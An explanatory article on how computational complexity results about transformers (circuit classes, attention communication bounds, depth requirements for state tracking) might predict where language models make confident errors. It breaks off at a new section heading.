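# Using computational complexity to predict where language models make confident errors

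## What is being predicted, and the computing concepts it needs

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory, sequential steps and communication that any method of solving them requires. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it to the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. They have proved that certain kinds of transformer cannot do certain tasks, whatever values training gives to their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Some of these researchers think that people who deploy a model could use such proofs to predict which queries it will get wrong, including those it answers confidently.

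Suppose a hotel chain gives a model 500 guest reviews, 243 positive and 257 negative, and asks whether most of them are positive. The model says yes, with no caveat. It would classify nearly all of the reviews correctly one at a time, but it gets the tally wrong. This query was riskier than, say, a request to find the review that mentions a broken lift, and the chain might have been able to know that beforehand. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version of this test on real hotel reviews in *Lost in Transmission*, and they argue that practitioners can anticipate such failures.

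### Confident errors and concentration

Write $a(q)$ for the model's answer to a query $q$, $a^*(q)$ for the correct answer, and $c(q)$ for the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. (Researchers extract that number in several ways, for instance from the probability the model gave to its answer or from a percentage it states on request.) Fix a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9. The answer is a confident error when

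$$a(q) \neq a^*(q) \quad \text{and} \quad c(q) \geq \tau.$$

If the model gave its wrong verdict on the reviews a confidence of 0.95, the verdict is a confident error at this threshold. At 0.6 it would be an ordinary mistake, and a system that passes doubtful answers to a person could have caught it.

A forecast is useful if it picks out a group of queries that holds more than its fair share of the errors. The concentration of a group $G$ measures this:

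$$\text{concentration}(G) = \frac{\text{errors in } G \,/\, \text{all errors}}{\text{queries in } G \,/\, \text{all queries}}.$$

Say a model answers 10,000 queries in a month and makes 200 confident errors. Counting over a long document accounts for 500 of the queries and 60 of the errors. This group has 30% of the errors and 5% of the queries, so its concentration is 6. (Dividing the group's error rate, 12%, by the overall rate, 2%, gives the same number.) A label attached to queries at random would score about 1. Tiny groups can score very high. A group made of one query that happened to produce a confident error would have a concentration of 50 here, but it isn't useful. So the share of errors that a group contains also matters, and in this example 140 of the 200 errors are outside the counting group.

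Calling the hotel chain's mistake predictable could mean that models fail at majority counts as a kind of task, that a given model starts to fail at around a certain number of reviews, or that this query, with these 500 reviews, was likely to come out wrong. Each forecast needs different evidence. A theorem can support a claim about a whole kind of task. Predicting the number of reviews at which a given model starts to fail requires measurements on that model, or at least a theorem with explicit numbers. Flagging a single query requires recognizing that it contains a majority count, which users seldom point out, and ideally knowing how close the vote is, which nobody knows before counting.

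### One pass through a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the two operations inside a layer. The attention step computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Information from review 3 can therefore reach the position where the model forms its answer only through attention.

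In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so what the model computes at review 3 cannot depend on review 400 or on a question that comes after the reviews. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. A single pass is one run through the layers, which produces one token.

Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation whether it reads five reviews or 500. Longer text only adds work within each round, which the hardware does in parallel. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" as its first token must therefore do all its counting in one pass through its layers.

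The model gets more rounds of computation by writing intermediate text. It appends each new token to the text and runs again over the longer input, so every token adds a pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. A model that has written "112 positive out of the first 230" no longer needs to recover that number from the reviews. This intermediate text is called chain of thought, or reasoning tokens. Theorists treat the number of reasoning tokens as a resource, like running time, and study how fast it must grow with the input. Most impossibility results about transformers concern a single pass without reasoning tokens.

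### Circuits and the classes built from them

Theorists study what a single pass can compute by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates, without loops, that turns a string of input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how long the calculation takes on hardware with unlimited parallelism. Circuits are a better comparison here than older models of computation that read their input one symbol at a time, because a transformer also works in parallel, across positions, and has a fixed stack of layers. Each circuit handles only one input length, so a solution to a problem is a circuit family, with one circuit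 for each input size $n$.

AC0 is the class of problems that circuit families can solve with constant depth and polynomial size (at most some fixed power of $n$), using NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. If each review is already represented as a bit, with 1 meaning positive, then "Are all of these reviews positive?" is in AC0 because a single AND gate computes the answer.

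TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but adds threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed number. A single threshold gate can answer "Are most of these reviews positive?" Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, is also in TC0, though less obviously. The circuit has one threshold gate for each $k$ from 1 to $n$, which tests whether at least $k$ of the inputs are ones. The count is exactly $k$ when the gate for $k$ outputs 1 and the gate for $k+1$ outputs 0, and an OR of these checks over all odd $k$ gives the answer. The number of gates grows in proportion to $n$ while the depth stays the same.

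In NC1, circuit size is still polynomial, but each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the cups are rearranged by a list of $n$ shuffles. A circuit can find where the ball ends up by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so that 500 shuffles become 250, then 125, and after nine rounds a single rearrangement. Nobody knows how to do this in constant depth, even with threshold gates. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists composition problems of this type among the candidates for a task that is in NC1 but not in TC0.

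P and NP are much larger classes, which theorists usually define by running time on an ordinary computer. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. An algorithm can start at the first point, mark every point one step away, and repeat from the newly marked points until it finds no new ones. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find solutions that quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold together (for example, this nurse or that one works Monday, and nobody works two nights running).

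Each of these classes contains the one before it:

$$\text{AC0} \subsetneq \text{TC0} \subseteq \text{NC1} \subseteq \text{P} \subseteq \text{NP}.$$

Majority is provably outside AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. No such proof exists for the rest of the chain. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it is not even known whether TC0 equals P. The chain is relevant to language models because several groups have proved that a single pass of a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute only what is in TC0.

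### Growth, worst inputs and unproved conjectures

A hardness label, which is easy to overinterpret, is a theory-based classification of a task as easy or hard for a given kind of model.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) defines a task as a family of problems, one for each input size $n$, with a single finite description covering them all. A task is "hard" if no single transformer of fixed size solves it at every $n$. At any particular $n$, a large enough model could in principle store all the answers in a lookup table. So we can't tell from a hard label alone whether models start to fail at 50 reviews or at 50 billion. For example, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) points out that the limits on parity that Michael Hahn proved in 2020 seem to take hold only for unrealistically long inputs,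 and that other researchers have since built transformers that compute parity reliably for practical purposes. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Peng says that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that larger problems then defeat that model too.

Most of these results are also about the worst input. To prove a task hard, one need only show that for each large input size there is an input on which the machine fails. Typical inputs can be far easier. If 480 of the 500 reviews are positive, a model that reads only a handful will get the majority right, and the hard cases are votes like 251 to 249. Fortnow (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, observes that good tools now often solve or approximate practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, both among the hardest problems in NP. He adds that this label used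 to be a reason to give up on a problem and is now a reason to try other approaches. One exception to the focus on worst cases is the lower bound that Peng and colleagues prove on how often a single attention layer fails at a task of combining facts, averaged over all possible sets of facts and queries. Such a bound is more useful for predicting errors, though real queries are not a random draw from all possible ones.

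The proof that majority lies outside AC0 is unconditional, and so is the single-layer result just mentioned. But the claim that a single pass cannot decide whether a route exists in a large graph rests on a conjecture, for instance that TC0 and NC1 differ. Nearly everyone in the field believes they differ, but nobody is close to proving it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no explicit problem is known to be out of reach for threshold circuits deeper than a small constant, and that strong lower bounds are missing even at depth three. Peng and colleagues also needed a conjecture, similar to P ≠ NP but about memory, to extend their argument from one layer to many. In December 2024, Peng and others proved a limit for multilayer transformers on certain composition tasks without relying on a conjecture.

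Widely held conjectures sometimes fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which theorists had built many conditional results, held that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models produced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% on that news, then raised it to 96% in November after AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of the several hundred mathematical results OpenAI had released earlier in October brought it closer to being resolved. If the conjecture behind a hardness label were disproved,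 the proof of that label would no longer hold, but models that had been failing at the task would not start succeeding as a result.

An "easy" label is weaker still. The proofs that put transformers inside TC0 only set an upper limit on what they can compute, so calling a task in TC0 "easy" means only that these proofs don't rule it out. Even where someone has written down weights that solve the task, training may never find them. Theorists use "expressivity" for what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and "learnability" for what training finds. Most of the theory is about expressivity.

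### Five recurring tasks

The same few tasks appear throughout this literature because each isolates one thing a longer query might require. The last column gives the smallest of the classes above known to contain each task.

| Task | Definition | Everyday query that contains it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Given a list and a position $i$, return the item at position $i$ | "Is review 212 positive?" | AC0 |
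| Majority | Given $n$ bits, decide whether there are more ones than zeros | "Are most of these reviews positive?" | TC0 |
| Parity | Given $n$ bits, decide whether the number of ones is odd | "With all its negations, does this clause allow subletting or forbid it?" | TC0 |
| Function composition | Given tables for two functions $g$ and $f$ and an item $x$, return $f(g(x))$ | "What is the profession of John's mother?", with lists of mothers and professions in the prompt | AC0 |
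| Graph reachability | Given a directed graph and two nodes $s$ and $t$, decide whether a path leads from $s$ to $t$ | "When this program ends, does `x7` hold the value that `x6` started with?" | P |

Whether a task counts as hard depends on which resource the theorist measures. Function composition is as easy as looking up an item in a list if the measure is circuit depth, but Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer fails at it once the tables defining the functions are long enough. Majority needs only one threshold gate, but Schnabel and colleagues class it as hard because a running count has to pass from the early tokens to the late ones.

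Researchers who use computational complexity to study language models' errors fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that architectural limits cause the errors, so a task's complexity can be used to predict them. The second holds that a model can overcome those limits by generating enough reasoning tokens, so researchers should predict whether it will generate enough. The third holds that a model's training data explains its errors better than the task's complexity does.

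## The case from depth: what one pass through the layers cannot compute

Researchers who attribute these errors to the architecture usually start with its fixed number of layers. A longer input doesn't add sequential steps of computation, but some tasks seem to need more of them as the input grows. If they do, every model, whatever its training data, gets some instances wrong beyond a certain input size. The model must also answer after the last layer, even if the calculation is incomplete.

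The argument combines the proof that a single pass stays inside TC0 with the claim that certain tasks lie outside it. That claim is still a conjecture for nearly all tasks people would give a language model.

### Rebuilding a transformer as a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the upper bound in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by constructing the circuit. They assume that the vector at each position, and every intermediate value, fits in $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. A string of that length has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table of polynomial size. The table has one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit is 1. Counting the NOT gates at the bottom, its depth is three.

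The circuit then copies the transformer step by step:

1. A table turns each token and its position number into a vector (depth 3).
2. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, a table computes how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. All $n^2$ tables work side by side (depth 3).
3. For each position, a block of threshold gates adds up the $n$ scores. Call its depth $d_\oplus$.
4. Tables divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the vector at $j$ (depth 3).
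5. A second block of threshold gates adds up the $n$ weighted vectors (depth $d_\oplus$).
6. A table applies the feed-forward network at each position (depth 3).

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer. A transformer with $D$ layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,D.$$

For 80 layers, the depth is $723 + 160\,d_\oplus$ whether the input contains five reviews or 500, because a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Only the additions in steps 3 and 5 need threshold gates.

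Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one small program can generate the circuits for all input lengths, a property called uniformity. Without uniformity, a circuit family could contain a different precomputed answer for each length, and some such families solve problems that no algorithm can solve. Comparisons with classes like P would then mean little.

The assumption about precision allows $c \log_2 n$ bits, which on very long inputs is more than the 16 or 32 bits real models use to store numbers, whatever the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain why theorists don't fix the number of bits. If they did, a position could no longer spread its attention evenly over a growing input, and the whole model would be limited to AC0, where it could not even take a majority vote.

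More precision doesn't help much either. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰*, proved that the TC⁰ bound still holds when every number has polynomially many bits, for example $n^2$ bits for $n$ tokens. A lookup table for numbers that long would need exponentially many rows, so Chiang's circuit computes the arithmetic directly. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, add up $n$ of them, and approximate exponentials with a truncated series. Older proofs that transformers can simulate any computer assume infinite precision.

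Better training data cannot lift this bound, but the bound applies only to a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

### Five cups

The five cups are again in a row, in positions numbered 1 to 5, and the ball is under the cup at position 1. Someone makes eight swaps, in this order: 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 2, 3 and 4. Where is the ball now?

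A person follows it with a finger. The finger goes to 3, then to 5, stays there for the third swap, returns to 1, stays for two more swaps, moves to 2, and stays there for the last swap. That takes eight steps, and each depends on the one before.

The faster method merges neighbouring shuffles. We can write a shuffle as five digits, where the first digit is the new position of the cup at position 1, the second is that of the cup at position 2, and so on. Swapping the cups at positions 1 and 3 is then 32145.

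| Round | Shuffles left |
|---|---|
| Start | 32145, 12543, 14325, 52341, 13245, 12354, 21345, 12435 |
| 1 | 52143, 54321, 13254, 21435 |
| 2 | 14523, 24153 |
| 3 | 25341 |

The first digit of the last shuffle is 2, which matches the result found with the finger. Merging eight swaps took three rounds, and merging $n$ swaps takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects form the symmetric group $S_5$, and merging a list of them into one is called its word problem.

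A better-designed circuit can track a light switch in a fixed number of rounds. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the circuit only has to decide whether their number is odd, and parity is in TC0. With cups, the order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 moves the first cup to position 5, while the reverse order moves it to position 3. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is NC1-complete, meaning that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a list of five-cup shuffles.

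Barrington's construction represents "true" by a shuffle that moves all five cups in a cycle, and "false" by leaving the cups alone. It computes "A and B" by doing A's shuffle, then B's, then undoing A's, then undoing B's. If A is false, A's two steps do nothing and B's two steps cancel, so the cups end where they began. The same happens if B is false. If both are true, and the two cycles are suitably chosen, the four steps amount to another five-cup cycle. Each level of the original circuit makes the list of shuffles at most four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length. The construction fails with four or fewer cups, because after a few levels the do-and-undo pattern can only leave every cup in place. *(How) Do Language Models Track State? (2025)* accordingly gives five objects as the point at which tracking becomes NC1-complete.

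A constant-depth threshold circuit that solved the cup problem would yield one for every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. If the classes differ, no transformer can answer the cup question in a single pass for every list, however long.

Problems with the same structure as the cup problem are not rare in real prompts. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a Python version, with lines like `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`, and a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma trade coins. Tracking five nurses' shifts through a month of trades in a group chat has the same structure. There is also a chess version, in which twelve moves exchange two pieces and the question is whether a rook ends up back on its starting square.

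Wording the same events differently can remove the hardness. The chess proof assumes moves are written as a starting square and a target square, and Merrill and colleagues say that standard notation, which also names the piece, may be easier. They also point out that an existing test of whether models can track objects in a story is not NC1-complete in the format its designers used. In the nurses' case, if every message states who now has which shift, the model only has to find the latest mention. So labeling all "tracking" queries as hard would be wrong for many of them.

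A failure on this kind of query also doesn't show that depth was the cause. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested GPT-5 and a Code World Model, a language model trained to simulate Python line by line, on lists of 8 to 128 five-variable shuffles. Both became less accurate as the lists grew. But the Code World Model writes out every variable after every line, so it isn't restricted to one pass. It failed mostly because it miscopied the next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, it got 90% of the final states right even after 128 steps.

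### The other excluded tasks, and what each exclusion assumes

Peng and colleagues reach a similar list of tasks with a simpler argument about memory. A program can compute any position's vector in the first layer with a few nested loops, storing only the loop counters and a partial sum, which take about $\log n$ bits. For the second layer, it recomputes each first-layer value when needed instead of storing it. This is slow but keeps the memory small for any fixed number of layers. A single pass therefore lies in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory.

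L contains TC0, so the memory bound is looser than the TC0 bound, but it connects transformers to well-studied questions about memory. NL is the version of L in which the machine may guess. Finding a route through one-way streets is in NL, because a machine can guess the route one junction at a time and store only the current junction. Most theorists believe that L and NL differ.

| Task | Example query | Out of reach unless |
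|---|---|---|
| Tracking five or more shuffled objects | "Who has the night shift after all these trades?" | TC0 = NC1 |
| Evaluating a formula of ands, ors and nots | "Does this record pass the nested filter?" | TC0 = NC1 |
| Connectivity with two-way links | "Does any chain of shared addresses link these two accounts?" | TC0 = L |
| Reachability with one-way links | "Can a change to this file affect that one?" | L = NL |
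| Satisfiability with two options per condition (2-SAT) | "Can we seat everyone, given these either-or requests?" | L = NL |
| Linear equations modulo 2 | "Which switches turn off all the lamps?" | L = Mod 2L |
| Satisfiability of if-then rules (Horn-SAT) | "Do these eligibility rules contradict each other?" | L = P |
| Evaluating a general circuit | "What does this spreadsheet's last cell show?" | L = P |
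| General satisfiability | "Is there any roster that meets all these conditions?" | TC0 = NP |
| Permanent of a matrix | "In how many ways can 30 nurses fill 30 shifts?" | (no assumption) |

Mod 2L is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a guessing machine with logarithmic memory has an odd number of successful runs. The conditions L = NL, L = Mod 2L and L = P come from Peng and colleagues. The condition for two-way links follows from the TC0 bound because, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, that problem is among the hardest in L. The TC0 bound also supports some of the other limits. If someone proved that L = NL, the memory argument against reachability would fail, but reachability would still be out of reach unless TC0 also equaled L.

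The last row combines three results. Eric Allender proved in 1999, without relying on any conjecture, that the permanent lies outside the most strictly uniform version of TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had placed transformers only in a slightly looser version, so they still needed an assumption. Chiang's bound places transformers in the strictest version, which removes that need. The result for general planning, which asks whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal, also needs no assumption, because planning can require polynomial memory, which is provably more powerful than logarithmic memory.

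Both of these problems are hard for ordinary computers too. No one has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0, and the two classes might still be equal. P contains nearly everything that a customer would expect software to get right, so the case from depth lacks proof for the tasks where predicting errors would be most useful.

### TC0, NC1, L and NL after the proofs of 2026

These problems were still open as of October 2026, although AI systems had settled many other old problems that year. Kolaitis and Sengupta remarked in August that TC0 might equal P, which would have been wrong if anyone had separated TC0 from NC1 by then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the theoretical results that OpenAI released in early October, has 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, and none of them is about TC0 versus NC1 or L versus NL.

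One entry comes close, the proof that L = RL = BPL, which Fortnow also picked out from the release. It means that coin flips add nothing to what a machine can do with logarithmic memory. RL lies between L and NL, so the proof closes part of the gap between those two classes, but guessing might still be more powerful than flipping coins.

Catalytic machines provide further evidence that L ≠ NL is still unproven. These machines may use memory that is already full of other data, as long as they restore it at the end. With logarithmic working memory they can solve everything in NL, so a proof that L ≠ NL would show that they can solve problems outside L. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026), from October, still lists whether they can do so as an open question. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Moon reported the same month doesn't affect the exclusions in the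 table, since none of them assumes the hypothesis.

Nobody has proved that TC0 ≠ NC1, although the known lower bounds look close to what a proof would need. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, with $c$ about 2.41. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that the two classes would be different if the same kind of bound held for an NC1-complete problem with every $c$ above 1.

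### When depth grows with the input

The merging method needs about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a transformer whose depth grows at that rate should be able to track the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that it can in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, which studies transformers that repeat a block of middle layers about $\log_2 n$ times. These models can recognize every regular language, a class that includes the cup problem, and can also decide reachability. They cannot solve problems as hard as any in P, such as circuit evaluation and Horn-SAT, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm, which few theorists believe.

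The result also turns into a statement about ordinary models with a fixed number of layers. In the version where each layer has its own weights, lists of length $n$ need

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. Following 500 shuffles takes 41. A model with 32 layers has enough for 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers has enough for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding up in the formula.) These figures are guarantees that suitable weights exist, so the true limits could be higher.

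This considerably weakens the case from depth, at least for tracking. If an 80-layer model loses track of the ball after 50 swaps, its number of layers can't be the reason, because there are weights that would let it solve the problem. The failure must come from the weights that training produced.

By the same kind of calculation, 32 layers are enough to solve reachability for networks of 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for networks of about two billion. These figures are of limited practical use because the construction needs $n^3$ blank tokens as scratch space for a network of $n$ points, which is more than two million tokens for 128 points. It also uses some attention heads that look at later tokens, which text-generating models don't have.

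Merrill and Sabharwal then checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained small transformers on 100 million sequences from $A_5$, the half of $S_5$ that consists of shuffles made from an even number of swaps (it is just as hard), and recorded the longest list that each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Across models with 6 to 24 layers, the depth $D$ needed for length $n$ fitted the line

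$$D = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad r^2 = 0.93.$$

Doubling the number of shuffles required about five more layers, close to the four predicted in theory. On this trend, six layers can follow about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 300. Making the network wider helped far less, since doubling the width at six layers added only about seven shuffles. This is the best evidence that depth predicts where errors begin, but it comes from the best of several training runs on networks that did nothing except compose shuffles. A model trained on ordinary text would not necessarily use its layers as efficiently, and its limit may be much lower.

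In an earlier experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on the word problems for $A_5$ and for another 60-element group, whose word problem is in TC0 even though the order of multiplication matters. The transformers needed more layers for longer lists with both groups. Either transformers cannot express the constant-depth solution that threshold circuits have for the second group, or training fails to find it. Under either explanation, it would have been a mistake to predict that the second problem would be easy for transformers because it is in TC0.

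### Counting operations instead of layers

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, estimate that a language model performs about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations on a prompt of $N$ tokens with vectors of $d$ numbers, whatever the prompt asks for. A small Llama model, for example, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked the model to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. They argue that a model can correctly complete a task that requires more steps than it performs only by accident. Their theorem states that a model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate if the prompt contains a task of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher, where $n$ is smaller than $N$.

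The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which establishes that more time allows a computer to solve more problems. The theorem guarantees that some problems need more than quadratic time, but it doesn't identify matrix multiplication, or any other task on the paper's list, as one of them. The argument also requires a lower bound on the time every method takes, whereas $O(n^3)$ is an upper bound for a single method.

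Their matrix example shows the difficulty. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps, but Fortnow reports an algorithm from October 2026 that takes about $n^{2.25}$. Even the schoolbook method fits the budget of $N^2$ operations for a prompt of $N$ tokens. Writing two such matrices into a prompt takes at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which is more than $n^3$ for every $n$. For $n = 100$, the budget is at least 400 million operations, and the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications.

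Counting operations and counting layers can also give opposite labels. Matrix multiplication is easy by depth, because each entry of the product is a sum of products, which constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. Tracking swaps is easy by running time, because following 500 swaps takes 500 steps, far fewer than $N^2 \cdot d$, but it is the standard hard case for depth. Anyone who labels queries by "complexity" therefore has to say which resource they mean.

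The budget of $N^2 \cdot d$ covers only one token. In another of Sikka and Sikka's examples, the prompt asks for every string of length $k$ over a given vocabulary. With two symbols there are $2^k$ strings, far more than $N^2 \cdot d$ when $k$ is large. But the model runs again for each token, so its total work grows with the list. It will eventually run out of space or money, but that is a practical limit, not the one in the theorem. Sikka and Sikka briefly reply that reasoning models don't avoid the theorem's limit this way, because each step is still a pass of the same kind and the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. The second point is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on how many tokens a task needs and how many the model gets, which the theorem leaves out.

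Memorised answers are another gap. A model can correctly state that the hundredth prime number is 541 without computing any primes. Sikka and Sikka count an answer that is correct by accident as a hallucination, since the model did not carry out the task. That definition is legitimate, but it cannot be used to predict wrong answers, because a model could "hallucinate" on every query in a group and get all of them right. The theorem is also stated for agents, most of which can run code. When an agent passes a problem to a solver, the result is no longer limited by how much the model can compute in its own passes. Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems as a remedy and accept that several models together can do more than one.

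The paper's boldest claim is that models cannot check answers beyond a certain complexity either, so using one agent to review another "will in general not work". In its example, a reviewer must confirm by brute force that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which means comparing it with about $10^{17}$ others. But Sikka and Sikka impose the brute-force condition themselves. A method from 1962 can confirm this in about 400 million steps, far fewer than the small Llama model uses for 17 tokens, though that doesn't mean the model could carry out the method in one pass.

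Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for a matrix product. The test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results, which takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. A wrong product passes at most half the time, and a few repetitions make a mistake very unlikely. A reviewer can confirm that the route is shorter than 400 kilometres with one addition per city, but no known method can quickly determine whether any shorter route exists when there are many cities.

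## The case from information flow: composing facts and counting

Finding the profession of John's mother takes two lookups, and a majority vote takes one threshold gate, so a limit on depth can't explain why a model with dozens of layers would get either wrong. Some researchers therefore look at how much information attention can carry to the position where the model writes its answer.

### Faye, Grace and Xavier

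Peng and colleagues looked for a root cause of hallucination, which they define as answers that don't fit the training data or the prompt. In their opening example, taken from another group's work, a model got the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father wrong even though the prompt included both the father's name, Nicolas Chopin, and Nicolas's date of birth, April 15, 1771. Answering correctly requires composing two functions, father-of and birthday-of.

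They proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when the lists of facts are long. The prompt in their proof gives the mother of each of $n$ people (the function $g$), then the profession of each of $n$ mothers (the function $f$), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has $H$ heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Each head puts out a vector of $d$ numbers, and each number has $p$ bits. The layer must get some of these questions wrong whenever

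$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye has the table of professions, Grace has the table of mothers, and Xavier has the question about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace may send as much as she likes, so she tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so her message has to cover every mother. There are $n^n$ possible tables of professions, so identifying hers takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If she sends fewer, two tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ for at least one mother, and if that mother is John's, Xavier cannot know which profession is right.

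The three of them could run an attention layer together. At the position of "John", a head's output is one sum over all tokens divided by another. Faye can compute her tokens' share of both sums, which is $d$ numbers for the numerator and one for the denominator. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, she sends $H(d+1)p$ bits. If that were fewer than $n \log_2 n$ bits and the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could do what the first half of the proof rules out.

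The layer fails because it attends to both tables at once, so it collects information about professions before the name "Helen" is available. If the question had been about Helen herself, a head at the position of her name could have picked out the right entry directly.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error rate. Let $R = n \log_2 n - H(d+1)p$. Over random tables and questions, the layer is wrong at least a fraction $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ of the time. This bound is never more than a third. Real tables are less random. If nearly every mother is a doctor, Faye can describe her table in far fewer bits, and the bound is lower.

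Limited precision is not essential to the result. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved a similar limit for a layer whose numbers have unlimited digits. The proof must restrict the size of the feed-forward network after the attention step, because a large enough network could decode an entire table from a single long enough number.

### The bound in GPT-3's dimensions

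OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model has 96 layers with 96 heads each. Every token has a vector of 12,288 numbers, and each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. Suppose each number takes 16 bits.

The statement of the theorem calls $d$ the "embedding dimension", which for GPT-3 would be 12,288. In that case

$$H(d+1)p = 96 \times 12{,}289 \times 16 = 18{,}875{,}904,$$

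and $n \log_2 n$ exceeds this once $n$ is about 950,000. But the definitions earlier in the paper use a capital $D$ for the embedding dimension and $d$ for the size of one head's output, and the proof agrees with the definitions, since Faye sends one head's sums at a time. So the right value is 128. This gives 198,144 bits and a threshold of about 14,350 people. The error floor is 1.6% at 15,000 people and 18.5% at 30,000.

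Even the lower threshold is too high to apply to GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens. A prompt with 14,350 mothers and 14,350 professions contains 28,700 facts. Later models can read prompts that long, but the theorem covers only models with a single layer, and these have many.

Peng and colleagues observed failures at much smaller sizes. In tests run before January 21, 2024, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard prompts with two or three facts each. In one prompt, Jan's birthday is one year after Nancy's, and Nancy is seven years older than John. GPT-4 and Bard both gave the age difference between Jan and John as eight years, but it is six. In another, Aig is the son of Bef, Caf is the son of Aig, and the question is whether Aig has any grandchildren. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes, although the facts given don't determine the answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.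 They also let the models reason step by step, so the models weren't confined to a single pass.

The bound applies only from 14,350 people upward, so it can't explain a mistake about two people. But Peng and colleagues point out that results like theirs tend to overestimate what the machine can do. Faye can encode her table in any way she likes, while an attention head can only average. Real layers therefore probably fail with fewer people, though the theorem doesn't show how many fewer.

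### Longer chains for deeper models

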